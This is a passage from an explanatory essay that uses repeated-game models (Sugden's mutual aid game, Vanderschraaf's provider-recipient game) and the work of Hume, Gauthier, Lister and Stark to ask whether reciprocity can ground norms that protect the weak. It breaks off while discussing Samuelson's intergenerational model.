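# Whether reciprocity can ground norms that protect less capable agents

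## What reciprocity requires, and whom it seems to leave out

Reciprocity is the practice of returning good for good and harm for harm. Economists, biologists and philosophers use it to explain why self-interested agents keep promises, share food and leave one another's property alone. The explanation works best for parties of similar strength. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether it also extends to rules that protect the much weaker, mostly disabled people, the frail and animals. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the same question about humans and AI systems of unequal power.

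Suppose two farmers live on a remote road, with no court or police within reach. Each helps the other bring in the hay, and each knows that the help will stop if he shirks. An old man who can no longer leave his bed lives between them and owns a good well. Either farmer could run a pipe to it and leave him short of water. He could do nothing about it, and he will never be able to help anyone with the hay. The farmers clearly have reasons to treat each other decently, but do they have the same kind of reason to leave the well alone?

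The two farmers are tied by direct reciprocity, in which A helps B because B will later return the help, or stop helping A if A does not. In indirect reciprocity, A helps B because others see it and treat A accordingly. A farmer might carry water to the old man because the village will think better of him and lend him a plough. A norm here is a rule of conduct that most members of a group follow and expect others to follow, and people respond in some way to those who break it. A weaker (or less capable) agent is one that a stronger agent can harm with little loss to itself and that can give little or nothing in return. Weakness in this sense is relative, so the old man is weak compared with the farmers but might not be compared with a child who wanted his water.

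### The repeated donation game

The usual model of helping is the donation game, which *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) describes as a choice whether to accept a small cost, c, to give someone else a benefit, b. The benefit is larger than the cost. When two players each have this choice, each gets b − c if both help and nothing if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper loses c and the other gets b. If they meet only once, each saves c by refusing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both refuse, even though both would have gained from helping each other.

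Repetition can change this. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that the two will meet for another round. A run of meetings then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the totals for such a run: two steady cooperators each collect the reward for mutual help multiplied by that average length, while a defector who meets a conditional cooperator collects the large payoff once and the payoff for mutual refusal from then on. With the donation game's numbers put in, helping is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) and refusing is worth b. Helping is at least as good when

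(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

In words, what a player gives up by helping today (c) must be no greater than the value to that player of the partner's help next time (b), multiplied by the chance that there is a next time (w). This condition must hold for each player separately. With c = 1 and b = 3, the farmers need w to be at least 1/3. But suppose one farmer is feeble, and a day of his help is worth only half a unit to his partner. The partner's condition becomes w ≥ 2, which no probability can meet.

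| Chance of another round (w) | Helping, partner's help worth 3 | Refusing, partner's help worth 3 | Helping, partner's help worth 0.5 | Refusing, partner's help worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.63 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 | −5 | 0.5 |

A longer future makes helping an able partner more attractive, but it makes helping a feeble one less attractive, because the stronger player loses another half unit in every further round of mutual help. That loss is the same however much the feeble partner gains, so direct reciprocity gives the stronger player no reason to help, even when the help would save the partner's life.

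The same arithmetic covers restraint from harm. Suppose a farmer gains g each round by taking from someone, and the victim responds by doing him damage d in every round after the first. Restraint is the better policy when w ≥ g/d. If the victim can do no damage, d is zero, and the prospect of future dealings gives the farmer no reason to hold back, however likely those dealings are.

Usefulness alone does not protect the old man either. The well is worth a good deal to the farmers, but he cannot withhold it, so its water gives them no reason to stay on good terms with him. In both versions, an agent's protection comes from its power to change what the other party gets later.

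### Threats, equilibria and good standing

When w ≥ c/b, it is an equilibrium for both farmers to play "help as long as the other has always helped", because neither gains by departing from it alone. "Never help" is also an equilibrium, at any value of w, because a farmer only loses by helping someone who never helps back. So cooperation can last when the inequality holds, but the two farmers may not reach it.

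Some equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. The old man might announce that he will foul his well if anyone taps it. If the farmers believed him, they would stay away, and nobody would gain by acting differently. But once the pipe is in, fouling the well would ruin what water the old man has left, so a farmer who sees this will lay the pipe. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame-perfect if its threats would still be worth carrying out when the occasion arose. The farmers' threat to each other meets this standard, because after one of them has stopped helping for good, the other gains nothing by continuing. Very weak agents have trouble making credible threats even when they can do some damage, because striking back often hurts them more than it hurts the other side.

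Patient players can sustain almost any pattern of conduct, according to a group of results that game theorists call the folk theorem. Under mild technical conditions, if w is close enough to 1, a pattern can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more from it, on average, than he could secure if the others treated him as badly as they could. For instance, the farmers need not split the work evenly. At c = 1 and b = 3, one could help in every round and the other in every second round. The first would average 0.5 a round and the second 2.5, and both would still do better than if neither helped.

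Patterns of this sort can include a third party. Suppose the farmers' rule is that each helps with the hay and also carries water to the old man, which lowers his own payoff by another 0.5 a round, and that each stops helping the other if the other fails in either duty. A farmer who follows the rule gets 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 a round. One who drops both duties gets 3 once and nothing after. The rule holds if w is at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 for hay alone. The old man contributes nothing, but he gets his water because each farmer needs the other's help and would lose it by not carrying the water. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, used a repeated game as part of his reply to the charge that reciprocity abandons such people. But the folk theorem equally allows a rule that each farmer must help pipe the well dry and must shun a neighbour who refuses. Because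 the old man can secure almost nothing for himself, the theorem sets almost no limit on how badly he can be treated.

A norm of this kind also needs a way to tell punishment from misconduct. If the village thinks badly of everyone who refuses help, a farmer who shuns a shirker loses his own reputation, and people will stop shunning. An agent that has followed the norm has good standing, and the remedy is to let it keep that standing when it refuses to help a violator or punishes one. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated the evolution of norms under indirect reciprocity and found that a particularly simple norm emerged robustly. Under this norm, an agent earns a good reputation by helping the good or refusing to help the bad, and a bad reputation by refusing to help the good or helping the bad. Models of reputation face the problem of how such a norm should rate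 someone who never gives because he has nothing to give.

### Identity, record and class

All of this assumes that the parties can recognise three distinct things about one another: identity (who an agent is), record (how it has acted) and class (whether the norm covers it).

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible and predicts that even a decent man who wore it would steal and kill. Moehler restates the point in modern terms in *Contractarianism*, claiming that agents with no reason to fear social sanctions will exploit others. The ring works by hiding the wearer's identity, so the victims know what was done to them but not who did it.

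Past behaviour is harder to keep track of as groups grow. Direct reciprocity requires perfect recall of the last encounter with each partner, as *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out, and limited memory and misread behaviour make this difficult in a large, well-connected population. Indirect reciprocity replaces personal memory with reputation, which requires a more complex social norm. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) divides such a norm into an action rule, for treating people according to their reputations, and an assessment rule, for revising a reputation after each act. Everyone then depends on what others saw and how they judged it.

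Class gets less attention in these models, where every player is usually of one kind, but it matters a great deal for a protective norm. The farmers must be able to tell that the rule about water covers the old man but not an idle cousin who takes to his bed in haymaking season. They may mistakenly include someone like the cousin, or exclude someone whom the norm covers.

### Hume's creatures, Gauthier's bargain and Kavka's groups

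The best-known statement of the exclusion comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume argues that justice owes its whole merit to its usefulness, and he tests this by imagining other circumstances. If nature supplied everything in abundance, or if each person cared for others as much as for himself, nobody would have thought of property. In a famine or a shipwreck, the rules of justice lapse because they no longer do any good. On his account, justice applies between these extremes, when goods are fairly scarce and people are moderately selfish.

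He then supposes a rational species living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make them "feel the effects of their resentment". Humans would be bound by "the laws of humanity" to treat these creatures gently, but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume concludes that only the compassion of the strong protects the powerless from cruelty. He does not conclude that people may be cruel to them, because by justice he chiefly means the rules of property, contract and promise.

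*Hume on Resentment* observes that the equality Hume requires is the ability to make others feel one's resentment. This is d in the earlier calculation, the damage that a victim can do in return. It need not be great, and Hume was aware that the strong misjudge it. He thought that animals really are in the position of his imagined creatures. The Europeans in America made the self-serving mistake of putting the Indians in the same class. Hume wrote that their superiority "tempted us to imagine" this, and that they then threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

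Hume wrote that men acting together have the physical strength to keep women without property in every country, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" through charm and social skill. Even if his explanation is wrong, the case suggests that a group too weak to resist the strong when they are united may do better when its members deal with them one at a time.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to show that moral principles are principles of rational choice. His agents want only to satisfy their own preferences. They accept limits on how they do so because people who can be trusted to accept such limits gain from cooperation, provided that others accept them too. On this view, morality is the set of limits that these agents would agree to in a bargain. Cook's *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion* (2015) points out that if the disabled,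 the poor and the frail elderly cannot add to what cooperation produces, self-interested agents have no reason to agree on rules with them. People left out of the agreement then have no claim to the standing it confers. Most readers take this as a refutation. According to Cook, Gauthier would rather doubt the moral convictions that conflict with his theory than doubt the theory. Cook adds that the way societies treat the poor and the severely disabled may vindicate Gauthier's honesty.

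*Contractarianism and cooperation* (Stark 2009) uses a small example to show why bargaining leads to this result. Mary and Marty will share 100 dollars if they can agree on a division, and get nothing if they cannot. Marty is desperate and Mary does not much care, so she can hold out for 75 and he will accept 25. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and the division reflects how badly each of them wants to avoid it. Marty still gets something because Mary cannot have her 75 unless he agrees. If she could take the whole 100, she would have no reason to bargain. Stark argues more generally that agents of far superior ability can exploit or exclude the rest, and so have no use for terms that would forbid it.

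Gauthier does restrict the starting point of the bargain. Under what he calls the Lockean proviso, nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making the others worse off. Cook's reason for this is that people who accept terms out of desperation will keep to them only under coercion, which takes resources and is unstable. This is a reason to deal fairly with people whose willing cooperation one wants, so it does little to protect someone whose cooperation nobody wants.

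Hobbes had an older answer to this problem. As Moehler recounts, he assumed that people are roughly equal by nature because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. This is often true among healthy adults, and it has restrained many tyrants. But it doesn't protect infants, people with profound disabilities or animals, because they cannot plot or join forces.

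Even when weaker agents can reciprocate, the strong may be able to do without them. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the problem of group egoism. Morris (1998) explains in *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing* that theories of this kind tell each person to respect moral limits because he needs the cooperation of others, but he needs only enough "suitably placed" others, not all of them. Members of a powerful group may find all the partners they need within the group, and then they have no such reason to respect the limits in their dealings with a weak group.

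Kavka's problem exposes a gap in the farmers' rule about the water. The rule is an equilibrium, so neither farmer gains by abandoning it alone. But if they abandon it together and keep helping each other with the hay, each gets 2 a round instead of 1.5. More generally, protection that depends on the strong policing one another may fail if nothing stops them from agreeing to end it.

### Whether the norm lasts, and whether the weak have a claim

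If the farmers never talk it over and the old man has his water for the rest of his life, reciprocity has sustained a norm that protects him. That leaves open whether the norm gives him a claim of his own, so that a farmer who tapped the well would wrong him as well as break faith with the other farmer.

The philosopher Corey Katz explains what such a claim involves. A reckless driver who injures someone not only acts badly but wrongs that person, who then has a special standing to resent him, demand an apology and sue. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone in particular a directed duty. In the case of the well, reciprocity plainly supports a duty that the farmers owe to each other. The old man benefits from this duty, but it is not owed to him.

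Cook makes two objections to a proposal for including the incapable in contracts for mutual advantage. The proposal is that if many capable people care about children and the severely disabled, and refuse to cooperate with anyone who does not, even the indifferent have a selfish reason to treat these groups well. Cook's first objection is that the standing of the people protected this way is only derivative, because it depends on others' concern for them, whereas the contractors' standing rests on their own capacities. This objection applies however well the boycott works. His second is that the boycotters would have to be very altruistic to turn away useful partners. That objection is weaker against an established norm than against a lone protest, because in a repeated game, refusing to deal with a violator can be a boycotter's best response to what everyone else is doing.

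Robert Sugden, an economist who works in Hume's tradition, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, he considers a model in which a practice of aiding vulnerable people becomes a convention. He argues that, on Hume's theory, this convention creates moral obligations of humanity but not of justice. He also denies that the convention is mutually advantageous.

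A Humean could answer that the distinction fades with time. In Moehler's account of Hume, people who live under a convention long enough come to value it for its own sake and acquire a moral sense that approves of it. The farmers' grandchildren might sincerely believe that the old man has a right to the water. Their belief would make the norm more stable, since they would no longer drop it as soon as it stopped benefiting them. Whether the belief would also be true depends on what one takes a right to be, which can't be settled with the game theory.

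Other philosophers ground disabled people's claims of justice in something other than reciprocity. John Rawls rejected the idea that people's shares should depend on their power to threaten. In his theory, the parties choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents. Stark reads him as holding that persons have claims of justice simply as persons, whether or not they can take part in cooperation. On her reading, reciprocity settles only how those who do cooperate should divide what they produce.

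The two questions also need different evidence. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that a theory of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable from the objection that it protects them only contingently. A single model in which the protection holds is enough to answer the first. Answering the second requires a guarantee that the protection holds across circumstances, including those in which the strong find they can manage without the norm. If both farmers agree to tap the well, neither has let the other down, and tapping it is an injustice only if the old man has a claim of his own.

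## Mutual aid that includes people who can never contribute

Real people have lived under rules rather like those of the fictional farmers with their well. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities took up a voluntary collection when one of them was too sick or injured to work. Those who paid could expect the same help if they needed it. Robert Sugden modelled this practice as the Mutual Aid Game in his book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, he adds members to the game who fall sick as often as anyone else but can never pay.

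### The workers' collection

A group of n workers plays a repeated game that continues after each period with probability w. In each period, one randomly chosen worker is sick, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. For each contribution, the giver loses c and the sick worker gains b, where b is much larger than c.

Everyone begins in good standing. If the sick worker is in good standing, the rule requires all the others to contribute; otherwise, they keep their money. Anyone who fails to make a required contribution loses good standing, but he gets it back after any period in which he makes one.

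Suppose a worker skips one payment and means to pay next time. He saves c, and he suffers for it only if he is the next to fall sick, when he will miss n − 1 contributions of b. He may also be unlucky enough to fall sick several times running before he has a chance to pay. Taking all this into account, his expected loss is w(n − 1)b/(n − w), so paying is at least as good as skipping when

w ≥ nc/[(n − 1)b + c].

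With ten workers, c = 1 and b = 3, w must be at least 10/28, or about 0.36. In a very large group the threshold falls towards c/b, or 1/3, the same value the two farmers needed for the hay. The members also have to know who has paid, which is easy enough when the collection goes round a single workshop.

If two of the ten can never contribute, Sugden changes one clause of the rule so that these two are always in good standing. The other eight still contribute to whoever is sick, but each of them now receives seven contributions instead of nine when he is sick. The threshold rises to 10/22, or about 0.45. If five members cannot contribute, it is about 0.77. If six cannot, it reaches 1, and the rule could not last in any group that might ever break up. This is why Sugden says the practice can be a convention only if the proportion of vulnerable members is not too large.

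The two workmates who cannot pay give nothing back to anyone. A worker pays for them because otherwise his other workmates will stop paying for him.

### The Provider-Recipient Game

Peter Vanderschraaf designed a more elaborate game to answer the Vulnerability Objection. The objection is that a theory which bases justice on mutual advantage leaves out people who have nothing to contribute, and so is not a theory of justice at all. Vanderschraaf argued in 2011 that the critics presuppose a Contribution Requirement, under which justice gives a share only to those who can and do contribute, and that a theory of mutual advantage need not include it.

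He developed the reply in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). As *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) explains the reply, a system of mutual advantage requires each person to expect that others will restrain themselves towards her if she follows the rules and will stop restraining themselves if she breaks them. But some people can neither follow nor break the rules, because they are unable to pursue any interests and so cannot hold back from pursuing them. The two expectations don't determine how others should treat such people, and the Contribution Requirement is only one way to settle the question.

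In each round of the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game, the members pair up with new partners. One member of each pair, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other, the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer, or can reject it and destroy the good, so that neither gets anything. An inactive recipient can do nothing and gets whatever the provider gives. Roles are random, so a member who provides in one round may be an active recipient in the next and an inactive one in the round after. Vanderschraaf intends the inactive members to represent both the vulnerability that everyone faces at some time and people who are vulnerable all their lives.

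Ordinary members do better if providers give half of their good to every recipient than if they share only with active recipients or keep everything. Sharing does not make the good any bigger, but it acts as a kind of insurance, because half a good is worth more to someone who would otherwise have nothing than the second half is to someone who already has the first. Suppose a whole good is worth 1 and half a good is worth 0.71 (the square root of one half). Suppose also that a member is a provider half the time, an active recipient a quarter of the time and an inactive recipient the remaining quarter, and that providers meet active and inactive recipients equally often. The member then averages 0.71 a round if providers share with everyone, 0.60 if they share only with active recipients and 0.50 if they keep everything.

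Vanderschraaf also considers a member who meets only inactive recipients whenever he is the provider. Eriksson reports that even this member gains from sharing with everyone if he is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. Valuing half a good at 0.71 (more precisely, 0.7071) gives this figure if he is the provider in all his other rounds. Sharing then gives him 0.7071 in every round, instead of 1 when he is the provider and nothing when he is inactive.

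Sharing still needs enforcement, because an inactive recipient cannot punish a provider who keeps everything. The members therefore follow a rule that Vanderschraaf (2011) calls a "Humean strategy", which treats innocent and guilty members differently. A member is innocent until he offers an innocent partner less than half, and guilty from then on. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept what an innocent provider offers but reject every offer from a guilty one, even a generous one. A permanently inactive member never makes offers, so by definition he can never become guilty, whereas Sugden had to add a special clause to keep such people in good standing.

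With the same numbers, a provider who keeps a whole good from an inactive partner gains 0.29 once. After that he gets something only when he is the provider and his partner is again inactive, so he averages 0.25 a round, compared with 0.71 for an innocent member. Sharing is the better policy if w is at least about 0.39. Active recipients do much of the punishing, so a provider who seldom met one would have less to fear. If a guilty provider offers an active recipient half, she loses that half by destroying the good, and she has no reason to destroy it unless the others will hold it against her if she accepts.

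### A rival convention that leaves the providers richer

These models establish that aid to people who never contribute can be an equilibrium among self-interested agents. It does not follow that such agents would choose it. Suppose that mutual aid is worth 2 a round to each provider and that aid to the vulnerable costs him 0.5. If he follows the norm, he nets 1.5 a round. If he withholds the 0.5 while still taking part in mutual aid, he gets 2 this round, but the others then refuse to deal with him and he gets nothing afterwards. Following the norm is at least as good when

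1.5/(1 − w) ≥ 2, which simplifies to w ≥ 0.25.

In general, w must be at least the cost of aiding the vulnerable divided by the value of the cooperation that a violator would lose. When cooperation is worth a lot and the vulnerable need little, even a fairly short future is enough to protect them.

This threshold covers only a provider who fails the vulnerable but keeps helping his equals. In the farmers' case, a farmer who could shirk both duties at once had more to gain, and deterring him required w to be at least 1/2.

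Under a rival convention, the providers help one another and give the vulnerable nothing. Each provider then nets the full 2, as the farmers would if they agreed to tap the well.

| Chance of another round (w) | Provider's total if all aid the vulnerable | Provider's total if he alone withholds that aid | Provider's total if nobody aids the vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
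| 0.9 | 15 | 2 | 20 |

At w = 0.9, a provider who is the only one to abandon the vulnerable loses 13, but if all the providers abandon them together, each gains 5. This rival convention, under which all the providers abandon the vulnerable, can also be stable when the future is shorter. With the farmers' numbers, it requires a w of only 1/3, the same as for hay alone, so when w is between 1/3 and 1/2 it is stable and the protective norm is not. Sugden's workers face the same choice. If two members cannot pay, each of the other eight nets an average of 1.2 a period when the scheme covers everyone and 1.4 when it covers only the eight. Reciprocity can therefore sustain a norm that protects the vulnerable, but it does not ensure that providers will adopt that norm over the rival one.

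Eriksson's central criticism of Vanderschraaf is that the members of his group have good reason to want help during their own spells of inactivity, but would do better still under a rule that covered everybody except the permanently inactive. Punishment sustains the rule that includes the permanently inactive, and Eriksson asks why self-interested people would set up punishments that leave all of them with less. Vanderschraaf claims only that they can agree to share equally, not that they will.

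A group might still end up with the inclusive rule in several ways. One is that providers cannot tell who is permanently inactive, or can find out only by using resources to screen people. In the example, exclusion saves each provider 0.5 a round, so it isn't worthwhile if screening uses up more than that. Eriksson accepts that providers who could not tell the difference would probably share with everyone, as long as there were not too many permanently inactive people. But she thinks permanent and severe disability is usually fairly easy to recognise. If she is right, providers usually know enough to exclude these people, and better diagnosis would remove the uncertainty that this kind of protection depends on.

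People might also join the scheme before they know what will happen to them. A young worker may well want cover against an accident that would leave him unable to work for life, and his workmates may want the same. Eriksson allows that self-interested people might agree to such insurance, but it would not cover anyone who was severely disabled from birth. In *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice*, Cai quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who acknowledged that reciprocity as mutual aid cannot cover "chronic bad risks". An insurer would likewise refuse to cover a loss that was already under way.

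Sugden suggests that the rule might spread to cover people who can never contribute. People who are used to the principle that everyone who is not sick should contribute may easily come to read it as "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Or they may find it inhumane to deny a vital form of insurance to workmates who, through no fault of their own, cannot meet the entry conditions. This seems the most plausible of the three as history, but it depends on members extending the rule out of habit or compassion. Self-interest then gives each of them a reason to keep to it.

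### Impossible, contingent or improbable

The argument about Vanderschraaf's reply depends largely on what the Vulnerability Objection says. Chad Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* considers three versions: that a theory of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it protects them only contingently, and that it probably will not protect them. Van Schoelandt thinks Vanderschraaf's game answers the first, and the worked examples support this.

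Van Schoelandt concedes that theorists of mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection for the vulnerable, and so have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. Von Platz (2022) takes the opposite view in *The silver bullet*. He understands the objection to be that justice requires equal basic concern for the vulnerable and everyone else in all relevant situations, so a game in which the vulnerable receive concern in only some situations does not meet the requirement.

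Suppose medicine improved until ordinary members of Vanderschraaf's society were never inactive. They would no longer need anyone to share with them, and sharing with inactive people would only be a loss to them. A few people whom medicine could not help would still depend on that sharing. On a theory of mutual advantage, it is hard to see why the providers should go on sharing, since the only change is that they have become healthier. Most people would think the remaining patients had as strong a claim as before, and von Platz's version of the objection explains why. One could still give Van Schoelandt's answer, but that would mean accepting that the claim might lapse.

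The remaining charge is that inclusion is improbable, and he thinks this calls for research into what makes people vulnerable and what makes others more or less likely to include them. The rival convention strengthens the charge considerably because it benefits every provider more and can hold at lower values of w. Anyone who expects inclusion therefore has to identify something that favours it, such as the burden of screening or the spread of a simple rule. Some vulnerable people are protected on any version. As Van Schoelandt observes, hardly any society holds that a person's claims of justice lapse each night when he sleeps, and mutual advantage easily explains this, since sleepers wake up and can contribute again.

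### Looking for a hidden contribution

If the vulnerable do give something back, providers have a selfish reason to include them. Eriksson discusses several proposals based on this idea. Some rightly point out that disability depends partly on how a society arranges its buildings and work, and that a person with one severe impairment may contribute a great deal in other ways, as Stephen Hawking did in physics. But self-interested providers will pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if the extra contributions are worth more to them than the cost, and some people will not be able to contribute much under any arrangement.

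Other writers have looked for contributions that need no special ability. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested that severely disabled people raise the general level of trust in a society by being trusting. Eriksson doubts that this benefit justifies the burden on others, who can trust each other without it. She also considers the love that dependent people give to those who look after them. The main problem with relying on this love is that it sets an ugly condition. A person's food would depend on making her provider feel loved, and the provider could mistreat her without losing anything.

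Obeying the law could also count as a contribution, since even someone who can do little else can refrain from theft and assault, but providers will give little in return for the restraint of a person who could do hardly any damage if she tried. This is the g/d inequality from the farmers' case, with d close to zero. If all she gets in return is to be left in peace, she has no food.

Eriksson argues that without a hidden contribution, Vanderschraaf needs some other reason to drop the Contribution Requirement, and she thinks that reason is moral. He had criticised Gauthier for giving the bargainers property rights before they began to bargain, which in his view brought in part of a different theory of justice. If he replaces "contribute" with "contribute if you can" because the stricter rule has ugly results, he is doing something similar. The charge seems right if he is trying to derive justice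 from self-interest, but it has less force if he is mainly trying to explain the norms that people already have, as he has since described his aim. Eriksson finds the explanatory approach promising. She suggests that over most of human history, keeping track of which sick or injured people would never recover may not have been worth the effort, and people could have evolved an inclination to share with all of them.

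### Sugden's defence of Hume

Sugden denies that the inclusive rule is mutually advantageous because he imagines mutual aid growing out of tacit agreements between pairs of self-interested people, like Hume's two farmers. He observes that nobody would make such an agreement with a partner who could not give aid. Yet in his own game, everybody is better off with the inclusive rule than with no rule. The eight workers who can pay each net 1.2 a period instead of nothing, and the two who cannot pay also gain.

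The disagreement is partly about which comparison reciprocity requires. Cai points out that reciprocity may require only that every participant does better than they would without social cooperation, or it may require that each participant has something to gain from cooperating with each of the others. The inclusive rule passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one. However, the weaker test doesn't settle whom the providers should include, because they would pass it whether they covered everyone, only one another, or one another and their dogs.

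Sugden does not think Hume's account needs rescuing in any case. In Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, people come to regard the rules of justice as obligatory indirectly, because a single act of repaying a debt may do no visible good and has value only as part of a general practice. Duties of humanity, such as relieving misery, arise directly from sympathy. For Hume, the two kinds of duty differ in what causes the feeling of obligation, and duties of humanity need not be weaker. Sugden presumes that Hume thought a father's obligation to care for his children was just as strict as the obligation to repay a debt. He adds that eighteenth-century British law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes.

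A convention can strengthen such a duty. When someone deliberately withholds aid that people expect with good reason, the person who goes without feels resentment, and bystanders who follow the practice sympathise with her. Sugden holds that this is enough to make conformity a moral obligation in Hume's sense, even if the person in need could never have helped anyone. Once the inclusive rule is in place, the workers have both a selfish and a moral reason to support the two who cannot contribute. Sugden sees little point in asking whether the moral reason is one of justice.

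That is a good answer to anyone who thinks Hume left the vulnerable with nothing, but it is a weaker answer about how secure they are, because the expectations Sugden describes depend on the practice. If the workers had always covered only those who could pay, the two who could not would have had no well-grounded expectation of being covered and would have had to rely on sympathy alone.

### A theory that may include too much

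Vanderschraaf ended his 2011 article by arguing that, without a Contribution Requirement, a society based on mutual advantage might require its members to extend the benefits of justice to humans whom some people do not regard as persons, such as embryos, and to certain nonhuman creatures. He concluded that the real difficulty for the theory was that it threatened to be "too inclusive".

An inactive recipient only has to be present when the provider divides the good. Because the providers do all the punishing, the rule can name any beneficiary they can recognise, and each provider will follow it for fear of being punished by the others. A community could protect cattle in this way, or an oak tree. The fact that a stable convention could protect a class of beneficiaries is therefore no reason to choose that class over others, since the same is true of practically every other class. The providers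 need other grounds for deciding whom to protect.

### Duties that depend on those who are able

Andrew Lister argues in *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010) that our duties to share fairly depend on a reasonable assurance that those who are able to reciprocate will do so. On this view, someone who could contribute but refuses fails to treat the others as equals, whereas a severely disabled person who cannot contribute shows them no disrespect and keeps the same claim to a share as any fully cooperating member.

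In practice this is very close to Sugden's revised rule, which gives permanent good standing to people who cannot contribute, but Lister's reason is different. He thinks that people share fairly in order to live as equals who recognise one another as equals, and that relationship needs both sides. If I share with someone who is unwilling to share with me, I may make our holdings more equal, but I can't create the relationship on my own. This is why he thinks I have no duty to share with people who are unwilling to reciprocate, but still have one towards people who are unable to.

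Lister applies the condition only to duties of fair sharing. The duties not to kill or torture people, and to save a drowning man when doing so requires little sacrifice, hold even towards someone who would not return the favour, because life and great suffering matter whatever the relations between the two people. Much of what vulnerable people need most therefore does not depend on reciprocity. Lister also argues that justice, and not only the duty of aid, requires society to pay for the services that let disabled people take part in social life, because without these services they would live at the mercy of particular individuals.

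Lister accepts that, on his account, nobody can owe justice to a being wholly incapable of a sense of justice, because it cannot enter into mutual recognition, except perhaps if it once had the capacity or will acquire it. Cruelty to such a being would still be wrong, but as a breach of humanity rather than of justice. Lister would set a low threshold for the capacity, and agrees that people who cannot state abstract principles may still be capable of complex forms of reciprocity. Even so, most animals and some profoundly disabled people would be in about the same position as Hume's imagined creatures, protected by humanity but not by justice.

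Cynthia Stark reaches a similar position by criticising Rawls. Rawls adopted Hume's condition that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability. Stark argues that his theory does not need it. Bargaining theorists need the condition to explain why anyone accepts terms, but Rawls's parties do not know their own talents, so they cannot refuse terms on the ground that they would do better by dominating others. The condition is also in tension with Rawls's claim that natural talents are morally arbitrary.

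In his later work Rawls left out equal ability and assumed instead that all citizens can cooperate fully over a complete life. He meant to settle this case first and extend the theory to other people afterwards. Stark objects to the delay because, if only those who can cooperate have representatives when the parties choose the principles, nobody has justified the principles to the others, who will have to live under many of the same institutions. Wolf (2023), in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, similarly objects that using Hume's conditions to frame the choice leaves people who need lifelong care without representation.

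Stark would keep reciprocity. She thinks that people who help to produce something have a claim not to be exploited by their partners, which makes the ability to cooperate morally relevant. But the principle entitles contributors to a share without limiting shares to them. She would therefore have separate principles for relations among people who cooperate, where the danger is exploitation, and for relations with people who cannot, where the danger is neglect.

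Neither account relies on reciprocity to include the vulnerable. Lister includes them because they are moral equals who have done nothing to forfeit their claims, and Stark because they are persons. For both, these reasons apply before anyone has exchanged anything. A self-interested provider who did not share this moral commitment to including the vulnerable would find no reason in either account to prefer the smaller payoff.

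Reciprocity may still help to keep the arrangement going. Cai distinguishes reciprocity as a demand of justice from reciprocity as a limit on which principles people will support. Rawls thought that people tend to answer in kind, and that principles which ignored this would not last. Cai replies that ideas of a fitting return vary, and that risk-sharing institutions could foster a more generous idea, under which people would willingly support members who never repay them. Most contributors would probably still want to know that others who can pay are doing so. In the workers' collection, a man who sees an able workmate withhold his money has a reason to stop paying for that workmate, but not for someone who was born unable to work. If Lister is right, the contributor owed that person a share even before the first collection.

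## Support for the old, who will not live to repay it

The old man who lives between the two farmers may have spent forty summers bringing in other people's hay. The farmers will grow old too, and their children can see how they treat him. Suppose each generation supports only those old people who supported the generation before them. A worker then has a selfish reason to feed someone who will die before he can repay her, because the next generation will let her go hungry if she doesn't.

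Support for the old is a kind of indirect reciprocity, in which each person receives help from someone other than the person she helped. In the usual version, according to *The generational bargain*, workers invest in the young and provide for the old on the understanding, rarely discussed, that other generations will do the same. The bargain involves at least three generations.

### Samuelson's model and Binmore's loaves

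The economist Paul Samuelson published the standard model in 1958. In it, workers and retired people are alive at the same time, and the workers of one period are the retired people of the next. Cigno (2005), in *The Political Economy of Intergenerational Cooperation*, quotes Samuelson's "extreme assumption" that nothing will keep, so nobody can store food for old age. Under this assumption, Robinson Crusoe would die as soon as he stopped working. But in a society where "new generations are always coming along", workers can give part of what they produce to the old and later receive part of what their successors produce. The Economist (2017) describes this as the young lending to their parents and collecting repayment from their children.

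If each worker gives one unit of food, each old person receives as many units as there are workers per old person, or 1.5 when there are three workers for every two old people. In a population that is not growing, a worker gets back in old age only what she gave, but the exchange may still be worthwhile because food is worth more to her when she has none of her own.

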